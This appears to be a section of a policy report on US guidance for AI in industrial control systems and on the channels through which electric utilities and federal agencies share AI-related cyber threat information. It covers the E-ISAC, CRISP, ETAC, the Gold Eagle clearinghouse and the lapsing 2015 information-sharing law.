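The guidance is much more specific than the four NIST functions. It recommends sending data out of the control network to a separate AI system, so that the AI doesn't become a permanent way in for attackers. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility tried to exploit this kind of link between the office network and the controls.

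CISA and its partners also want operators to set thresholds at which a system stops using AI and returns to conventional control, like the 10% limit in the battery example. They warn that too many false alarms can distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment by hand. If that happened, nobody on shift would be able to use a manual fallback.

The DHS guidelines urge the most caution with AI that directly changes how equipment runs, because a problem could grow before anyone notices. They recommend points at which a person has to step in. CESER's CyPhyAI project will have to reconcile that advice with the need for speed.

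The new guidance partly addresses the weaknesses that GAO found. It lists AI risks with their effects on industrial systems and the sections that explain how to reduce them. Ten of the 17 sector assessments had not matched risks to ways of reducing them. The guidance defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences, but its list gives no likelihoods. The list shows that agencies can match remedies to risks without knowing the probabilities, but they need the probabilities to decide which remedies to pay for first.

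DOE is not among the agencies that wrote the guidance. The acknowledged contributors include the oil company BP and several cybersecurity firms, but not DOE. DOE may have commented informally, but its absence is surprising because power grids and pipelines depend heavily on operational technology, and CESER had been studying AI in energy systems for two years.

Like the DHS guidelines, the 2025 document is voluntary. Its advice on securing controllers has since become more urgent. In August 2026, five federal agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers across US infrastructure, according to Bureaucracy Times' *AI-Assisted Scripts Are Probing U.S. Industrial Control Systems* (2026). Such warnings also provide evidence on likelihood, which the SRMAs lacked in 2024.

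CISA may soon depend more on other agencies to interpret such evidence for each industry. Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, that the agency is looking for infrastructure experts who can "pivot from day to day" instead of advisers who focus on one sector. Generalists could help CISA respond to whatever is most urgent, but they would be less likely to know how a utility schedules a battery or what happens when a substation controller fails. CISA would need to get that knowledge from CESER and the companies.

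## How government and electric utilities share information about AI threats

Utilities and the government can already share information about AI threats through a council of chief executives, a threat-information center that NERC runs, and two programs that DOE supports. In July 2026 the White House added a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, but did not state a role for DOE.

### The chief executives' council

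The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) handles policy and emergencies. In April 2026 it listed 27 members, from Duke Energy and Southern Company to a municipal utility in Wakefield. The members included the heads of the trade associations for investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities.

Participation in the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is voluntary, and no federal agency regulates it, according to its charter (ESCC, 2023). The ESCC works with the government mainly through a DOE-led council of agencies, so CESER is its usual counterpart. A playbook sets out who does what in normal times and in a crisis. The ESCC also created a mutual assistance program in which more than 190 organizations help one another restore computer systems after a cyberattack.

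The council can set priorities, but it is poorly suited to sharing technical warnings. A chief executive who hears about a new AI-assisted attack can give the security team money and a deadline, but the team still needs to know which files, addresses or behavior to look for.

### The E-ISAC

NERC has run the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) since 1999. In December 2025, E-ISAC's chief executive told a House subcommittee that it had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations, and that its members represented over 85% of the electricity meters in North America (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*).

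A utility that notices a suspicious login can report it to the E-ISAC by name or anonymously. Analysts add context and post the result on a secure portal, marked to show how widely readers may share it. For urgent threats, the E-ISAC issues bulletins and holds conference calls, often within hours. NERC also sends alerts, and for some of them it can require companies to report their progress on a fix. NERC sent alerts about the SolarWinds attack and about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software.

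NERC keeps the E-ISAC separate from the staff who enforce its mandatory standards. If an intruder enters through a server that a utility forgot to patch, reporting the intrusion would help other utilities but could also reveal a violation that carries a large fine. Without the separation, the utility's lawyers might well advise against reporting it.

Even with the separation, a company may still stay quiet because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity. The E-ISAC also can't warn others about an attack that nobody has noticed.

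### CRISP and ETAC

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) helps with attacks that a utility has missed. It monitors data from participants' networks, and DOE's national laboratories help analyze the data using government intelligence. The E-ISAC manages the program and posts findings on its portal, so utilities outside CRISP also benefit. Ball testified that participants serve more than 90% of US customers. (The E-ISAC's lower figure of 85% covers meters across North America, so the two aren't directly comparable.)

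In its best public result, CRISP began reporting on the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon to DOE and participating utilities in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA described the group publicly.

AI could make some of the information utilities share less useful. Much of it is indicators, such as the address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If an attacker uses AI to rewrite the file for each victim, the fingerprint from the first attack is useless in the second. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility had Claude repeatedly improve its main program. Suspicious behavior, such as an office computer suddenly trying hundreds of passwords on a control server, is harder to disguise. E-ISAC analysts already search CRISP data for threats that automated checks may miss, and that work will probably become more important.

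The Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC), which DOE leads, brings company analysts and government experts together in person at NLR, a DOE laboratory, to work on classified and unclassified material. In five years, ETAC has grown from four utility partners to 17, including oil and gas companies, according to *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson* (2026), testimony for the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities.

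ETAC connects to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies in many sectors. Ball described the collaborative as a hub and ETAC as one of its spokes. If CISA learned of an attack on a type of controller, ETAC's analysts could work out how it could affect a substation or a pipeline.

Seventeen partners are a small part of the industry, so ETAC's value depends on how quickly its findings reach the rest of the industry. Aaronson credited ETAC with useful guidance on two of the decade's most serious cyber threats but did not name the threats. His institute's members take part in ETAC, so his assessment is not independent.

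Aaronson also argued that current law gives utilities too little protection from lawsuits when they cooperate with investigators. An agency may ask a utility to leave an intruder in its network so that investigators can watch. If the intruder then causes a blackout, customers may sue the utility.

### What the channels have carried about AI

CESER planned to brief the ESCC on its 2024 assessment of AI risks, but there appears to be no public account of the discussion. Industry statements since then have been general. The ESCC's April 2026 brochure calls the challenges of AI "novel and unknown." In testimony, Ball mentioned North Korean operatives who use AI tools and invented identities to get remote jobs at North American companies. Aaronson told Congress that less sophisticated attackers were using AI to improve.

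The administration took a more direct approach in early 2026, contacting the utility industry when Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers seemed close to releasing models that could help both attackers and defenders. Officials encouraged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the models meant for energy, Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026). Coe also serves on the ESCC's secretariat, so the council's staff probably knew of the contact, but he did not say it went through the ESCC.

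Coe's main point was that utilities must be able to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Many small utilities can't yet. DOE funds a program at Coe's association that assesses the security of public utilities' office networks and operational technology. The program isn't specific to AI, but utilities need to know what software they run before they can act on any warning.

DOE also finds flaws itself that it can pass on. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported that in November, DOE officials described using AI to find weaknesses in the grid.

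### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, and required it to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. It does not name DOE.

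The clearinghouse is responsible for coordinating groups that scan the same software, finding and confirming flaws, and setting priorities for repairs and patches.

EO 14409 also directs CISA to help local utilities and other small operators get cybersecurity tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. These are AI models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the NSA's director sets. Developers can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with it to select those partners. A utility chosen as a partner could search its own systems for flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

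All of this is voluntary for the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

The White House launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* described the Treasury as its manager, with contributions from CISA, the Defense Department, open-source groups and infrastructure operators. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not yet explained who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*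 (2026) described joint management by the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department, and a procedure for handling reports.

None of these accounts mentions a role for CESER, the ESCC or the E-ISAC. Those organizations may be involved informally, and individual utilities can join as infrastructure operators. A related presidential memorandum of June 5 includes the Secretary of Energy in work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, but not on flaws in grid software.

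### One flaw, from report to patch

Suppose a researcher uses AI to find a flaw in a program that utilities use to change the settings on relays, the devices that signal circuit breakers to open. The flaw lets an attacker change those settings without a password. The table shows how information about the flaw would move through the information-sharing system.

| Step | What happens in the example | Is the step documented? |
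|---|---|---|
| Report | The researcher sends the flaw to Gold Eagle | Yes |
| Check | Gold Eagle confirms it and merges four duplicate reports | Yes |
| Disclosure | CISA contacts the software vendor through VINCE, its existing platform for reporting flaws | Yes |
| Repair | The vendor writes a patch | Assumed; Gold Eagle can't order a repair |
| Delivery | Gold Eagle sends details to infrastructure operators | Yes, as a stated function |
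| Sector warning | The E-ISAC explains what the flaw could do to a substation | Usual E-ISAC work, but no documented link to Gold Eagle |
| Installation | A utility tests the patch on a spare relay, then installs it | Assumed; NERC's standards cover patching on important systems |
| Follow-up | NERC asks utilities about their progress | NERC has this power, but no documented link to Gold Eagle |

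The sector warning matters most in the days before a utility installs the patch. If the utility can't take the relays out of service until the end of the month, it needs another way to protect them until then. It could turn off remote access to the program, but only if somebody explains that the flaw is dangerous enough to justify the inconvenience.

In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said that CISA now issues fewer alerts and that NIST now adds context to only some of the flaws it records. He blamed lower federal staffing and funding.

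### A central clearinghouse or sector expertise

A central channel makes sense because many sectors use the same software. If a hospital finds a flaw in a program that utilities also run, utilities relying on an electricity-only channel might never learn of it. In 2021, CISA and companies spent months finding and fixing the Log4j flaw, and AI now finds flaws much faster. A clearinghouse can also help small operators that can't search for flaws themselves, as Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

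But deciding which flaws to fix first requires knowledge of each industry. Gold Eagle might receive two reports on the same day, one about a flaw in email software at 50,000 organizations and the other about a flaw in the relay program at 60 utilities. An official who counts affected organizations would put the email flaw first, but an engineer at the E-ISAC would probably start with the relays, because an attacker who controls them could cut off power to many of those 50,000 organizations.

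Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts doubted Gold Eagle from the start. They called the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organizations decide what to patch first. For the grid, that benefit depends on advice from people who know how utilities use the affected software.

Utilities also have more reason to trust the older channels. They have worked with the E-ISAC for 27 years, while Gold Eagle is less than five months old. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws. Companies may be most reluctant to report a flaw when no patch exists, which is when other users most need a warning. A large collection of unpatched flaws would also be a tempting target for attackers.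 The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about the threat data that EO 14409 would concentrate in federal systems.

The government could use both. Gold Eagle could collect and check reports from every sector, then send those that affect energy to ETAC and the E-ISAC for ranking and advice. ETAC already works with CISA's collaborative in this way. Copying that arrangement would cost little and fill the largest gap in the relay example.

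### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share threat information with the government or one another. The American Public Power Association (APPA) has explained that the law also covers public power utilities. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the law fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle.

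The law has become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods:

- It expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress later extended it to January 30, 2026.
- It expired again on January 30. President Trump signed a renewal on February 3 that lasted through September 30, as the law firm Orrick reported in *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).
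- A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The protections were therefore still in force on December 5, with six days left before they expired. Members of both parties support a 10-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants the bill to limit how the government can pressure social media companies over speech.

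Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on November 1 to include a 10-year renewal of the cybersecurity information-sharing law in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders need to share information faster. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill included the renewal and the Senate version did not. Electric utilities joined the campaign, according to *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

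Starks noted that a change of committee leadership in 2027 could affect the chances of a long renewal. Any such change would come too late for the December deadline.

The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, though the law's status may have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. Established E-ISAC members would probably keep reporting during a short lapse. Small utilities that have never shared information and AI companies new to the energy sector have more reason to wait.

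Daniel also thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI. The definitions would benefit from an update for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### ETAC's status and the rules for council meetings

Ball and Aaronson both asked Congress to authorize ETAC by law. The bill that Aaronson supported in January 2026 would write ETAC's mission into statute and give it legal tools for discussing sensitive subjects candidly. It is unclear whether the bill has passed. DOE has run ETAC without such a law, but without one, a future secretary could close the program more easily.

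Meetings between industry councils and agencies also lost their exemption from federal transparency rules when DHS ended its advisory framework in March 2025. Energy groups had often used the framework. CISA lists eight meetings of a task force on securing energy infrastructure between January and early May 2022, and several of a joint ESCC-government group on wildfires. After the framework ended, industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

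CyberScoop reported that the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, will fill a similar role. But it lacks the liability protections that companies valued in the old framework, and it expires every two years unless DHS renews it.

It also gives CISA more control over the councils, which used to choose their own members and leaders. CISA must now approve both and can appoint additional members. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that this could make the councils more consistent but less independent. DHS left many detailed rules to future bylaws.

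The change could be awkward for the ESCC, whose charter describes it as self-governed. It is unclear whether CISA has recognized the ESCC under ANCHOR-CI. The chief executives can meet with CESER either way, but they may be reluctant to discuss an unpatched flaw in their relays if they fear that a record of the meeting could become public.
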